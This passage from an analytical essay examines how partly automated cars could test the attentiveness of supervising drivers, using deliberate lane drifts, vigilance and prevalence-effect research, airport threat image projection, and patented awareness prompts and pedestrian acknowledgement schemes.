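Saito and colleagues came closest to Templeton's full sequence of drift, wait and recovery. They took the idea from "dual control", a branch of control theory in which a controller steers a system while disturbing it slightly to learn how it behaves. In their version, the uncertain part of the system is the driver. When the car was about to leave its lane, the controller held it half a metre inside the line instead of returning it to the middle. The driver then had ten seconds to steer back. If they didn't, the controller returned the car to the middle and began braking to a halt.

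Twenty students who had consumed no caffeine sat in a warm room after lunch and supervised the simulated car for an hour on a straight, empty expressway. Sixteen of them produced usable data, which covered 129 of these tests. Three people rated each driver's drowsiness from video of their face, so the researchers could check the car's assessments.

| | Steered back within ten seconds (pass) | Did not (fail) | Total |
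|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely drowsy | 21 | 12 | 33 |
| Less drowsy | 78 | 18 | 96 |
| Total | 99 | 30 | 129 |

The test's result was right 70% of the time, but passing every driver would have been right 74% of the time. Extremely drowsy drivers failed 36% of their tests and the others failed 19%, so a fail slightly less than doubles the odds that a driver is extremely drowsy. Of the 18 "false" fails, 11 came from drivers whom the raters considered significantly drowsy, but those drivers also passed 46 times. Counting them as drowsy would make the test look weaker, with failure rates of 26% for drowsy drivers and 18% for the rest.

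The test's design explains some of the false passes. The driver, not the car, caused the initial error, typically when drowsy hands pushed or dragged on the wheel. In 15 of the 21 false passes, one of the driver's hands had slipped off the wheel, and this seems to have woken the driver in time to steer back. The car also pulled on the wheel with up to six times its normal force to stay in the lane, and many drivers noticed that pull. The start of the test could therefore rouse drivers, who then had ten seconds to recover. A gentler error and a shorter deadline would probably give fewer false passes.

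Waiting for the driver's own mistake also made the test slow. On average, six and a half minutes passed between a driver first becoming extremely drowsy and the car registering a failure. An injected perturbation avoids that delay because the car can start one whenever conditions are safe. Although the system was a poor test, it was a good safety net. It stopped the car from leaving its lane every time, and it brought the car to a complete halt four times when the driver was extremely drowsy.

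### When an attentive driver lets the car drift

The most serious weakness of the method comes from its safety precaution, which is that the car drifts only when the next lane is empty. An attentive driver who has noticed the empty lane has little reason to hurry and may wait to see what the car does.

Several drivers in Witt and colleagues' study let a wheel cross the line, and the researchers suspected this was because the shoulder was wide and clear, so crossing wasn't dangerous. In a follow-up study, they triggered the errors when the car was close to another object, and drivers reacted significantly faster. A test next to a concrete barrier would distinguish attentive drivers from inattentive ones more clearly, but nobody could justify running it on ordinary drivers.

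Instructions can reduce the problem. Saito's participants knew that they should bring the car back to the middle of the lane whenever they felt it hold near the edge. A company could tell its safety drivers to correct any drift of more than, say, 40 centimetres, whether or not it looks dangerous, and treat failure to do so as a breach of procedure. Owners of consumer cars are harder to instruct. A manufacturer could still allow for tolerant drivers by acting only on repeated failures, but this won't help with someone who leaves every harmless drift uncorrected.

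### The risk to other people

Drivers behind the car may mistake a drift for a lane change or drunk driving, and brake or swerve. One drift an hour is unlikely to cause much trouble, but constant noise could. Romano and colleagues cite a European project that treated weaving as a sign of impaired driving when the standard deviation of a car's position in its lane was above 0.25 metres and the car was often within three or four seconds of reaching the line. In their own study, attentive drivers came close to meeting that definition when the steering errors were largest. Noise would have to stay well below this level, which makes a driver's response harder to detect.

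Even very reliable machinery fails often in a large fleet. Suppose a million cars each make six deliberate errors a day, and one error in 100,000 goes uncorrected because the driver does nothing and the automatic recovery also fails. That makes 60 uncorrected drifts a day, or about 22,000 a year. Most would be harmless because the car had checked that the next lane was clear. If that check is wrong once in a thousand times, about 22 cars a year would drift into an occupied lane.

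That last step assumes that the two faults are independent, which is optimistic. A dirty camera could hide a motorcycle and also make it harder for the car to locate the lane line. To reduce the risk, designers would want the check and the recovery to use separate sensors, and the car to run no test if either is in doubt.

On these invented figures, each injection has a one in 100 million chance of sending the car into an occupied lane. To be worth that risk, the tests would have to prevent at least as much harm as they cause, or roughly one comparable incident across the fleet for every 17 days of testing. That doesn't seem impossible, given how many people drive these cars, but it depends on how much more attentive the tests make them, which none of the experiments above measured.

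The balance looks better for test vehicles. At the same failure rate, a company with 500 of them, each making ten injections a day, would expect one uncorrected drift every 20 days, but it would also learn how often its safety drivers miss an incident. In the later essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018), Templeton argues that companies should measure this rate and combine it with how often the car needs help. If a car needs help every 13 miles, as Uber's reportedly did, and its driver misses one incident in 1,000, an error goes uncorrected every 13,000 miles. If the car needs help every 80,000 miles, a figure he attributes to Waymo, the same driver would miss one every 80 million miles. For comparison, he puts an ordinary driver's rate at one injury crash in two million miles.

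The calculation treats the car's errors and the driver's lapses as independent. Templeton thinks this is roughly fair, since drivers tend to concentrate harder in complicated traffic. But he admits that they also become complacent as the car improves.

Deliberate errors could be used to measure how often drivers miss errors. To be 95% confident that drivers miss fewer than one in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 tests with no misses. One safety driver who faced ten tests a shift would need 300 shifts. A team of 300 could finish in a day, but their average might hide one very inattentive driver. The result would also apply only to gentle drifts beside an empty lane, and a driver who catches all of those might still miss a pedestrian in the dark.

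### Blame and trust

When a Level 2 car drifts because of a software fault and hits someone, its manufacturer can argue that the supervising driver should have stopped it. That argument is much weaker if the car's log shows that the manufacturer's software caused the drift on purpose to test whether the driver was watching. People in nearby cars have not agreed to the risk of such tests, even if the car's owner might accept it in a contract. The manufacturer could reply that the tests prevent more crashes than they cause, but to prove this it would have to run them on public roads and compare crash data from similar cars with and without the tests.

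Deliberate errors may also damage the driver's trust in the car. Some loss of trust could be healthy, since in Volvo's experiments the drivers who crashed had trusted the car far more than the others. But owners who find the car unpleasant may stop using the feature, and they will have trouble telling a deliberate error from a real fault that needs repair. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, drivers were less likely to feel that the car understood them when they and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. A test that makes the car push the wheel the wrong way is likely to have the same effect.

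If the car corrects its deliberate errors automatically, drivers may respond too late to real ones. A driver who has seen the car drift and recover several times may assume the next drift is also a test and wait for the car to correct it. If the drift is a real failure, the car won't. The penalties in Templeton's scheme, an alarm and the loss of the feature, give drivers a reason not to wait, but only if every failed test is penalized.

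### Accepting a correction without switching off

In many cars, turning the wheel switches off the automatic steering. A driver who passed a test by correcting the car's drift would have to turn the feature back on each time, while a driver who ignored the drift would not have to do anything until the alarm sounded. The test would therefore penalise drivers for paying attention. For injected perturbations to work, the automatic steering has to continue after the driver corrects the car's course.

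Some cars let the driver steer without switching off the automated steering. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2024) calls this cooperative steering. The Ford and Nissan systems in the study stayed on when the driver moved the car within its lane. Tesla's system switched off until the driver reactivated it. General Motors' system stopped steering and resumed only after the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and let go of the wheel, sometimes with a delay.

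IIHS researchers surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used one of these systems. The owners watched videos, filmed from the driver's position, of an empty road, a pickup towing a trailer along the very edge of the next lane, and the same pickup weaving in and out of its lane. The researchers then asked them what they would do.

| Situation | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep hands off the wheel |
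|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 36% more likely with cooperative steering | Similar in both groups |
| Pickup on the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Weaving pickup | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers become reluctant to intervene because "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again". This is plausible, but most owners of each of the four makes believed that their system stayed on when they steered, including those whose system switched off. The owners who were mistaken can't have been consciously avoiding a nuisance they didn't know about. Mueller answers that the design may influence habits implicitly, whatever drivers think it does.

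The survey recorded what people said they would do, which may not be what they actually do, and Ford or Nissan buyers may differ from Tesla or Cadillac buyers. Hands-free driving doesn't easily explain the gap, because each group included one system that allowed it and one that didn't. The result suggests that cooperative steering would make drivers more willing to correct a small error during an attention test, which would reduce false fails.

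The system still needs a threshold for how much force counts as a correction. In the mode where the driver overrode the automation, George and colleagues set it at 0.2 newton metres, a very light touch, and the automation began to take control back once the driver had applied less than that for a second. In Saito's simulator, alert drivers applied an average of 0.34 newton metres just by holding the wheel. The wheels were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a threshold that low could pass a driver whose hand was only resting on the wheel. With a much higher threshold, drivers would have to push hard against the car's steering.

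One solution is for the car to check for a change in force that opposes the error and comes a human reaction time after it, rather than checking the force alone. As soon as the car detects such a change, it should remove the error and stop resisting. Drivers in the study by George and colleagues said they felt less in control when the automation pushed back, and they preferred light guidance that matched what they were trying to do.

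## Whether more frequent errors make supervisors more watchful

Deliberate errors might also improve drivers' attention, since someone who sees the car go wrong every few minutes has a reason to keep watching. If so, they would offset the irony of automation, in which people watch a system less as it improves. The argument has three premises:

1. People are more likely to miss an event if it is rare.
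2. Deliberate errors make errors less rare.
3. The added watchfulness also helps drivers catch real failures.

The second premise needs little proof. If a car makes one dangerous mistake in 200 hours, adding six deliberate errors an hour makes errors about 1,200 times as frequent. The other two premises are harder to establish, because in most of the relevant experiments people searched pictures or monitored instruments rather than supervising a car.

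### Rare events are easier to miss

Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, one reason is that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

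*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports that people also miss road hazards more often when the hazards are rare. Feedback may be part of the cause. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people missed road hazards more often when they were rare, but only if they got feedback on their answers, presumably because the feedback taught them how rare hazards were. A supervising driver gets similar feedback whenever the car handles a situation without help.

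People may also respond more slowly when hazards are rarer. In the laboratory experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, published in March 2026, people watched road scenes in which a sound could warn them of a hazard. They responded an average of 0.28 seconds after the hazard appeared when every scene contained one, and 1.67 seconds after when only half did. These figures come from two separate experiments, and 0.28 seconds is so fast that people were probably reacting to the sound alone. No one in these road studies was supervising an automated car.

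### Constant and changing reliability

An experiment on complacency suggests that the frequency of errors may matter less than whether it changes. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures than those with varying reliability.

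People monitored automation less well when its failure rate was constant than when the rate kept changing, even though some of the people in the constant condition saw it fail often. This doesn't fit well with the idea that more errors make people more watchful. A car that adds errors at a steady rate might therefore just make its automation slightly less reliable while keeping the failure rate constant. It might work better to run no tests for 20 minutes and then three in quick succession.

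The difference disappeared when people only had to monitor, and they then caught failures very efficiently. Supervising drivers are also supposed to only monitor, but many give themselves a second task, such as reading on a phone.

Molloy and Parasuraman later tested how well people detect a failure that happens only once, which is closer to what the owner of a good automated car faces. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), people with a simple task and people doing several complex tasks at once were more likely to catch the failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. People with a single complex task did equally well in both periods. People may monitor less well when they have too little or too much to do, and supervising a car on an empty motorway is a simple task.

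Methods other than deliberate errors can also make supervisors more watchful. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996) that people monitored automation better when a computer shifted tasks between them and the machine. A car could similarly prompt its driver to steer for a few minutes.

### Artificial signals

In a typical vigilance experiment, people watch or listen for a rare signal among many similar events. In *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, Reece (1973) concluded from several researchers' work that adding artificial signals to such tasks usually helps. In an experiment by Wilkinson, people had to tell half-second tones from slightly shorter ones. Adding 40 artificial signals identical to the real ones improved detection of the real ones but also produced more false alarms.

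The number of artificial signals seems to matter. Budin found that a few kept performance stable, while a large number made its usual decline worse. Baker and O'Hanlon found no significant benefit overall, although they used an unusual artificial signal, a second display that lit up beside the main one. In his own experiment, Reece kept the rate of real signals constant and made artificial ones more frequent during the session. This counteracted the decline about as well as making the real signals more frequent did.

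Researchers have two main explanations for the decline. According to expectancy theory, people estimate how often signals occur and pay attention accordingly. Each signal they miss lowers their estimate, which leads to more misses. A deliberate error could break that cycle, but only if the driver notices it or the car points it out afterwards. According to arousal theory, monotony lowers alertness and almost any stimulation helps. McGrath found that people did better at a visual task when they heard varied, unrelated background sounds. If deliberate errors help mainly by making drivers more alert, playing the radio might work as well as making the car swerve, and it would be much safer.

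What people expect also affects when they pay attention. When McGrath and Harabedian spread the gaps between signals evenly from nine seconds to five minutes, people were more likely to catch a signal the longer they had waited for it. When nearly half of the gaps were under a minute, the pattern reversed. Drivers who learn that tests never come close together may therefore relax after each one. To prevent this, the chance of a test in the next minute should be the same no matter how recent the last one was.

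### Better detection or a readier response

People can catch more errors either because they have become better at telling errors from normal driving or because they now respond to weaker evidence. Signal detection theory separates these. Let H be the share of real errors that a driver corrects, and F the share of normal moments in which the driver intervenes needlessly. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

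The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the driver distinguishes errors from normal driving. The criterion, c, is higher when the driver wants stronger evidence before acting.

A change of criterion alone could explain the rise in misses in Wolfe's baggage result, from 7% when targets were common to 30% when they were rare. Suppose people also raised false alarms on 7% of harmless bags when targets were common, which gives a d′ of about 2.95. If sensitivity stayed the same when targets became rare, false alarms would fall to 0.8% as misses rose to 30%. Caruso and colleagues report that the prevalence effect generally works mainly through the criterion. Reece describes a similar pattern in vigilance tasks, where people usually become less willing to report a signal but no worse at perceiving it.

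Requiring stronger evidence before reporting a rare event can be rational. According to a formula by Broadbent that Reece cites, people should report a signal only if what they observe is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely with a signal as without one, where p is the probability of a signal. That threshold is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 1%. But the formula treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% falls to 1.

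Results are mixed on whether inserted targets improve sensitivity. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared one person searching with inserted targets against two people searching without them, with the same workload per person. The insertions raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. When people searched for letters hidden in visual noise, the odds were about nine to one that the insertions increased hits and six to one that they increased false alarms, but only three to one that they improved sensitivity. With blurred discs that imitated tumours, hits and false alarms both rose again, and sensitivity was about the same.

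Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues got a more favourable result in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). They had 102 students look for a T among misshapen Ls. Adding 50 known targets to 250 ordinary trials raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. The students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%, so Becker and colleagues attribute the gain to sensitivity. But false alarms were so rare that a small change in the criterion would have been hard to detect. Chen and Howe tested only 13 people with inserted targets, so they could easily have missed a modest gain in sensitivity.

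Supervising drivers may only need to be more ready to respond. An unnecessary touch on the wheel does little harm, although needless hard braking can cause a crash. Being more ready to respond might have helped the Volvo drivers who watched the road but still hit the obstacle. It wouldn't help a driver who is looking at a phone, unless the tests also made that driver look up more often. Search experiments provide little evidence on whether they would because, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays in view until the searcher moves on. A pedestrian may be in view for only a few seconds.

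### Fictional weapons in airport baggage

Airports run a large attention test of this kind, called threat image projection. The X-ray machine inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it inserted one. If it did, the screener checks the X-ray image again with the inserted item removed. If not, staff search the bag. The system records whether the screener caught each inserted item.

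A screener's score is the percentage of inserted items that the screener detects. In the European Union, screeners who score below a set threshold must have extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Because every inserted item is a threat, the score doesn't count false alarms. Some systems for checked baggage avoid this problem by showing complete prerecorded images of bags, some with threats and some without.

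The most detailed evidence comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, who analysed 1.2 million inserted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many insertions it takes to score someone reliably. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have reliability

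R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This formula fitted the airport's data well. On average, each screener needed 125 insertions for a reliability of 0.7 and 481 for a reliability of 0.9. If the same figures held for a safety driver who faced ten deliberate errors a shift, the company would need about 13 shifts to compare the driver roughly with colleagues and 48 to do so precisely. As average scores at the airport rose above 90%, the number of insertions needed for a reliability of 0.7 increased from 93 to 189 because the screeners' scores became so similar. The company would likewise need more tests if it used a lane drift that nearly every driver corrects.

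Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners caught 79% of these items, a lower rate than for the inserted images. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the real item. Performance on artificial threats therefore predicts performance on real ones, but a screener who catches 90% of the artificial threats should not expect to catch the same share of real ones.

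The third premise requires that inserted threats make people better at finding real ones, which prediction alone does not show. All the screeners in this study worked with inserted threats, so there was no comparison group. Their scores improved over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just got used to the images. Becker and colleagues likewise treat a direct benefit as a possibility. Any benefit may be small at the rates airports use. This airport inserted threats into only 2.9% of bags, and people in the laboratory still miss many targets at about that prevalence.

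### Telling artificial errors from real ones

Some inserted threats look fake because they lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray or appear to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 professional screeners 600 images with inserted threats, along with many harmless images. Screeners found threats at an odd angle more often, by about 6.5 percentage points, but were no better at finding threats that passed through other objects. The overall effect was small because only about one threat in six was badly angled. If none had been, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

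Screeners therefore don't seem to rely on spotting fakes. The bags distorted the results more, since the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points when Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest ones. Tests in cars have a similar problem, because a deliberate drift happens only when the next lane is empty, whereas a real failure can happen in heavy traffic.

Drivers may recognise tests more easily than screeners do. The airport's two image libraries each held about 1,000 threat images, and staff replaced at least a tenth of them every year, whereas there are far fewer kinds of error that a car can make safely. With 1,200 deliberate errors for every real one, a driver who assumes that a drift is a test will almost always be right.

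Airports reduce the harm from such guesses by requiring the same response to real and fictional threats. Screeners must press the button before learning whether a threat was real, so they gain nothing by waiting. A driver may gain by waiting if the car corrects its own deliberate errors. However, Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the system hasn't inserted one. A driver might make the same mistake if the car announced which errors were tests.

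### Driving with an event every three minutes

The closest evidence from driving comes from two simulator experiments in which drivers had to intervene about every three minutes. In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, de Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016) tested 24 people in the first experiment and 27 in the second, and warned all of them that the automation might fail or switch off. Each person drove manually and at three levels of automation.

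| Event | Manual driving | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks towards the road | Braked after 3.7 s | Braked after 3.8 s |
| Stop sign appears on the screen | Braked after 0.9 s | Braked after 0.9 s |
| Car in front brakes hard | Braked after 1.5 s | Braked after 1.0 s |
| Automation switches off silently before a red light | Does not apply | 8 of 24 people ran the light |

People responded to the obvious events about as fast with full automation as without it. They braked sooner for the car in front with automation, partly because the automation followed it more closely. De Winter and colleagues conclude that the participants were alert and ready to intervene. They contrast these response times with the 3.5 seconds that drivers in an earlier study took to respond to an unexpected automation failure.

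But the drivers often missed the silent failure. The car slowed as it approached a red light, then gave up control without any signal 12 to 20 metres before the junction. A third of the drivers let it roll through, even though the automation failed this way twice in every fully automated drive. Frequent events kept drivers ready for a pedestrian or a stop sign, but did not ensure that they noticed when the automation stopped controlling the car.

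The experiments cannot show that frequency kept people alert, because no group experienced the same events rarely. Each drive also lasted only 6 or 12 minutes, less than the 20 minutes it took for complacency to appear in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. A side task on the same screen also kept people looking forwards. Even so, 17 of the 27 people in the second experiment said that full automation made them complacent or distracted. Most participants in both experiments also found it more frustrating than driving themselves. Some of the frustration may have come from being unable to override the automation, but owners who felt the same way could stop using the feature.

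### From lane drift to a missed pedestrian

In visual search, the benefit of extra targets depends on how similar they are to the real ones. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looking for any kind of tool found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But when a water bottle appeared in 44% of images, people were no better at finding a gun that appeared in 1%. Becker and colleagues had people search for both a T and an O, and found that the more often one letter appeared as an inserted target, the more the insertions helped people find real examples of that letter. Eye tracking showed that people's eyes went to shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, and that they didn't inspect more of the display.

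Drivers notice a lane drift because the car moves relative to the lane lines. But a car that has failed to detect a pedestrian keeps driving as before, so the driver has to notice both the person and the fact that the car isn't slowing down. If drivers learn to look for whatever the tests contain, frequent drifts may lead them to watch the lane lines and possibly pay less attention to the pavement.

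Drifts could still help more generally, by keeping drivers alert or reminding them that the car makes mistakes. But a driver who knows that the car sometimes steers badly may still not expect it to miss a pedestrian. Some of Volvo's drivers hit the obstacle even though they knew from their training that the car could not detect it. Varying the errors, for example by adding late but safe braking, would bring the tests closer to the failures that matter, although no test on a public road can safely simulate missing a real pedestrian.

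Airports deal with the equivalent problem by running covert tests alongside the inserted images. Buser and colleagues recommend doing this often, so that screeners expect real threats as well as fictional ones. A company could test its safety drivers similarly on a closed track, by sending a foam dummy into the path of a car set not to brake. Such a test would be much harder to arrange for the owner of a consumer car.

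## Requiring drivers to acknowledge pedestrians and other prompts

An acknowledgement requirement can test more directly than a deliberate drift whether a driver has noticed a child at the kerb. A drift can show only whether the driver is watching the car's position. With an acknowledgement requirement, the car drives normally, and the driver must respond within a set time to a prompt or to something the car has detected. Because the car makes no deliberate error, the main risk is that responding distracts the driver.

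Some prompts require drivers to perceive much more than others. A driver can press a button when a light comes on without looking at the road. The driver has to look outside to answer a question about a nearby car, and has to find a particular pedestrian in order to name or mark that person. Much of the detail about these prompts comes from patents, which describe what a company's engineers proposed but don't establish that anyone installed it or that it worked.

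### Uber's awareness challenge

Donnelly, Haban and colleagues (2020), in *Vehicle operator awareness system*, describe an "awareness challenge" for the operators of self-driving vehicles. Uber first applied for the patent in August 2018, five months after the Tempe crash. With the patent's example timings, a challenge works like this:

1. The car chooses a task, such as pressing a particular button, and a response interval of 30 seconds.
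2. It starts a timer and gives a soft notification, such as a row of lights that go out one by one.
3. For the first ten seconds, no response counts.
4. If the driver performs the task between the tenth and the thirtieth second, the challenge resets, possibly with a new task and new timings.
5. If the driver doesn't, a harsh notification begins at 30 seconds, such as an alarm-clock sound that grows louder.
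6. If there is still no correct response ten seconds later, the car brings itself to a safe stop, for example on the shoulder.

The ten-second rule prevents drivers from responding at once and then ignoring the challenge for the rest of the interval. It is also odd because it doesn't count quick responses, which are normally good evidence of attention. The driver has to keep track of the lights inside the car. For operators with a good record, Donnelly and colleagues suggest moving the cut-off to as late as 25 seconds, which leaves only five seconds to respond.

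The car can pick the interval and the cut-off at random so drivers can't learn a pattern. It can also shorten the interval on an empty highway or when testing new software, and lengthen it on a demanding road to avoid distracting the driver. A supervisor can grant a longer interval as a reward for good performance. Drivers may like this, but it means fewer checks on experienced drivers, who may be growing complacent.

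A 30-second interval between challenges could miss long lapses in attention, such as the 26.5 seconds the Tempe operator spent looking down. If a driver fell asleep just after responding, and the next challenge started as soon as the interval ended, the car would travel for 40 seconds before it began to stop, covering about 700 metres at 40 mph.

Passing the button version shows that the driver was awake and watching the lights. In *Systems and methods for autonomous vehicle operator vigilance management*, VandenBerg and Swears propose estimating the operator's vigilance from responses to a set of prompts, each requiring a different interaction with the vehicle. The variety makes it harder to respond out of habit, but a driver could probably still perform many such tasks without looking through the windscreen.

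A later patent application, *Vehicle Operator Awareness System* (2025), shows that the awareness challenge is still being pursued. It keeps the timer, a notification that changes as time passes, and the safety stop, but its new claims leave out the early cut-off and the questions about nearby objects.

General Motors has patented gentler prompts. *System and method for closed-loop driver attention management* (Green, Salinger and colleagues, 2016) describes a flash at the edge of the driver's vision that lasts 50 to 500 milliseconds and may end before the driver can turn towards it. A sensor checks whether the driver's head or eyes moved. The car can also give a message, such as one about a rest area, about every five minutes and allow the driver three to five seconds to respond with a look, a spoken reply or a touch. If the driver doesn't respond, the car escalates to vibration and speech,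 and eventually slows down and stops.

A related patent, *System and method for auto-correcting an autonomous driving system*, describes using the driver's reaction to a useful message to learn what an attentive response looks like. This could reduce how often a test wrongly fails people who respond slowly, provided they were paying attention when the message arrived.

GM's production cars use responses to alerts too. The company's *How hands-free driving tech is shaping safer driving habits* lists response time, along with blinking, among the signs of fatigue its system monitors. According to Chevrolet's *driver attention assist* page, if a driver has ignored earlier alerts, the car will slow to a stop unless the driver steers, uses a pedal or accepts a message on the display. Accepting the message shows that the driver is conscious, but not that they have looked at the road.

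### Questions about the scene

In a companion patent with the same title, Donnelly, Haban and colleagues (2020) propose asking drivers about the car's surroundings. The car's sensors detect an object and record features such as its type, colour and location. A speaker plays a question such as "what color is the car to your right?" The driver answers aloud, and the software compares the answer with what the sensors recorded. A correct answer raises the driver's score, and the system can show drivers how they rank against their colleagues.

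These questions make the driver look outside, but they also indicate where to look. Someone reading a phone could look up, see a blue car, say "blue" and go back to the phone. A correct answer therefore shows that the driver looked after hearing the question, but it is weak evidence that the driver was paying attention in the minute before.

A question about the colour of a van that has just turned off would be harder to cheat on, because the driver would need to have seen the van already. But many attentive drivers would fail, since a van's colour rarely matters. It would be fairer to ask about things a driver needs to know, such as whether there is a cyclist behind on the right.

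The software's own mistakes would also cause false fails. If it identifies colours correctly 95% of the time, a driver who is always right will still fail one question in 20. This error rate is tolerable if a company looks at averages over many shifts, but not if a single wrong answer stops the car.

### Labels as evidence of alertness

Uber applied for another patent five days before the Tempe crash. Cohen (2021), in *Context-dependent alertness monitor in an autonomous vehicle*, starts from the fact that a company may want its operators both to stay alert and to label objects on the road for training the car's software.

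Cohen worried about "overloading the user" with separate systems for these two jobs. An operator who is busy labelling an object might miss an alertness prompt, which would go on their record and might make the car pull over or switch off its automation. Even an operator who responded to both systems would have more to distract them from the road.

Cohen's solution is to count each label as evidence of alertness. Labels and responses to alertness prompts reset the same timer, and the car gives a prompt only when the timer runs out. Operators can label objects without being asked, by pressing a button whenever they see, say, an overpass, by choosing among several buttons, or by describing the object into a microphone. If the software cannot reliably identify an object, it can also outline the object on a display and request a label.

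An unprompted label is better evidence than a response to a light, because the operator must have noticed something outside the car. It also doesn't interrupt the operator. In Cohen's description, however, any label resets the timer, even an incorrect one. Engineers might discover wrong labels when they prepare the training data, but only after the drive is over. An operator who labels every overpass may also be paying little attention to the pavement.

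### Turning a detected pedestrian into a test

None of these patents describes a complete pedestrian test, but their components suggest how one could work. The car would first detect people and estimate their position and movement. It would then need to select which pedestrians to test the driver on. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers nine metres in six seconds, so on a narrow street almost anyone on the near pavement could step in front of a car that is six seconds away. To keep the number of tests manageable, the car would need to consider which way people are facing and walking, as well as how far away they are.

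The driver then needs time to respond. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a car that brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared needs about 30 metres to stop. If the pedestrian comes into view 80 metres ahead, the driver has 3.7 seconds to acknowledge them before the car must start braking. If a parked van hides the pedestrian until the car is 40 metres away, the driver has only 0.7 seconds. In that case, the car should respond to the pedestrian without scoring the driver.

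The car also has to match each response to the right pedestrian. One button is not enough when there are people on both sides of the road. Separate left and right buttons would help, as would having the driver say "pedestrian left". Gaze tracking would leave the driver's hands and voice free, but it often picks out the wrong object in a crowd.

A driver who presses "left" every three seconds would match every pedestrian on the left, so the software also has to count reports that match no pedestrian it has detected. But such a report might refer to a real person the car has missed, and penalising it would discourage the most useful thing a supervising driver can do. A company can have someone check the video from its test vehicles to see whether a person was there, but nobody does this for the owner of a consumer car.

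Failing to acknowledge one pedestrian shouldn't have drastic consequences, because attentive drivers will miss some too. Suppose attentive drivers acknowledge 90% of the pedestrians in the test and drivers on their phones acknowledge 20%. If the misses are independent, an attentive driver would miss two in a row 1% of the time, and a driver on a phone 64% of the time. The car could reasonably point out the pedestrian and slow down after one miss, then sound an alarm after a second in a row.

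If a driver reports a pedestrian before the car points them out, passing the test shows that the driver found the pedestrian without help. If the car first outlines the pedestrian on a display or announces "pedestrian on the left", the driver can pass just by following those directions. Such a prompt may make the pedestrian safer, but it is more a warning than a test of attention.

A car could wait two seconds for the driver to report a pedestrian unprompted, then reveal the pedestrian's position if no report came. Only the unprompted report should count as a pass, because otherwise drivers would learn to wait for the car to show them the pedestrian.

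### Marking pedestrians on a screen

Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction*, tried out a screen for marking pedestrians, though they meant it to help the car rather than test the driver. Eighteen people in a simulator played Tetris on a phone while the car drove itself. When the car came to a pedestrian whose intentions were unclear, an alarm sounded. The car assumed that the pedestrian would cross and began to slow six seconds later unless the driver overruled it. Some pedestrians did want to cross, but the driver was meant to keep the car moving for those who were looking at a phone or facing away from the road.

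Each person tried four ways of overruling the car. In three of them, a screen showed what the car had recognised, with a red box around the pedestrian.

| How the driver overruled the car | Screen showed what the car had recognised | Correct outcomes | Car failed to stop for a crossing pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the accelerator | No | 89% | 4 of 54 |
| Pressing the accelerator | Yes | 87% | 6 of 54 |
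| Pressing a button on the wheel | Yes | 79% | 8 of 53 |
| Touching the pedestrian on the screen | Yes | 91% | 4 of 53 |

Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that sharing the car's recognition data can divide drivers' attention. The comparison between the two accelerator versions barely supports this, since the gap of two percentage points is about two trials and was not statistically significant. The gap between the button and the touchscreen is larger, at 13 trials. The researchers suggest that touching the pedestrian worked better because drivers acted where they were looking, instead of looking at the screen and pressing a button elsewhere. This is plausible, but they report no significance test for this gap in accuracy. Participants still slightly preferred the button.

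Touching the screen is a flawed test of attention because it proves only that the driver found the red box on the display, not that they noticed the pedestrian. Some participants complained that the box made the pedestrian harder to see.

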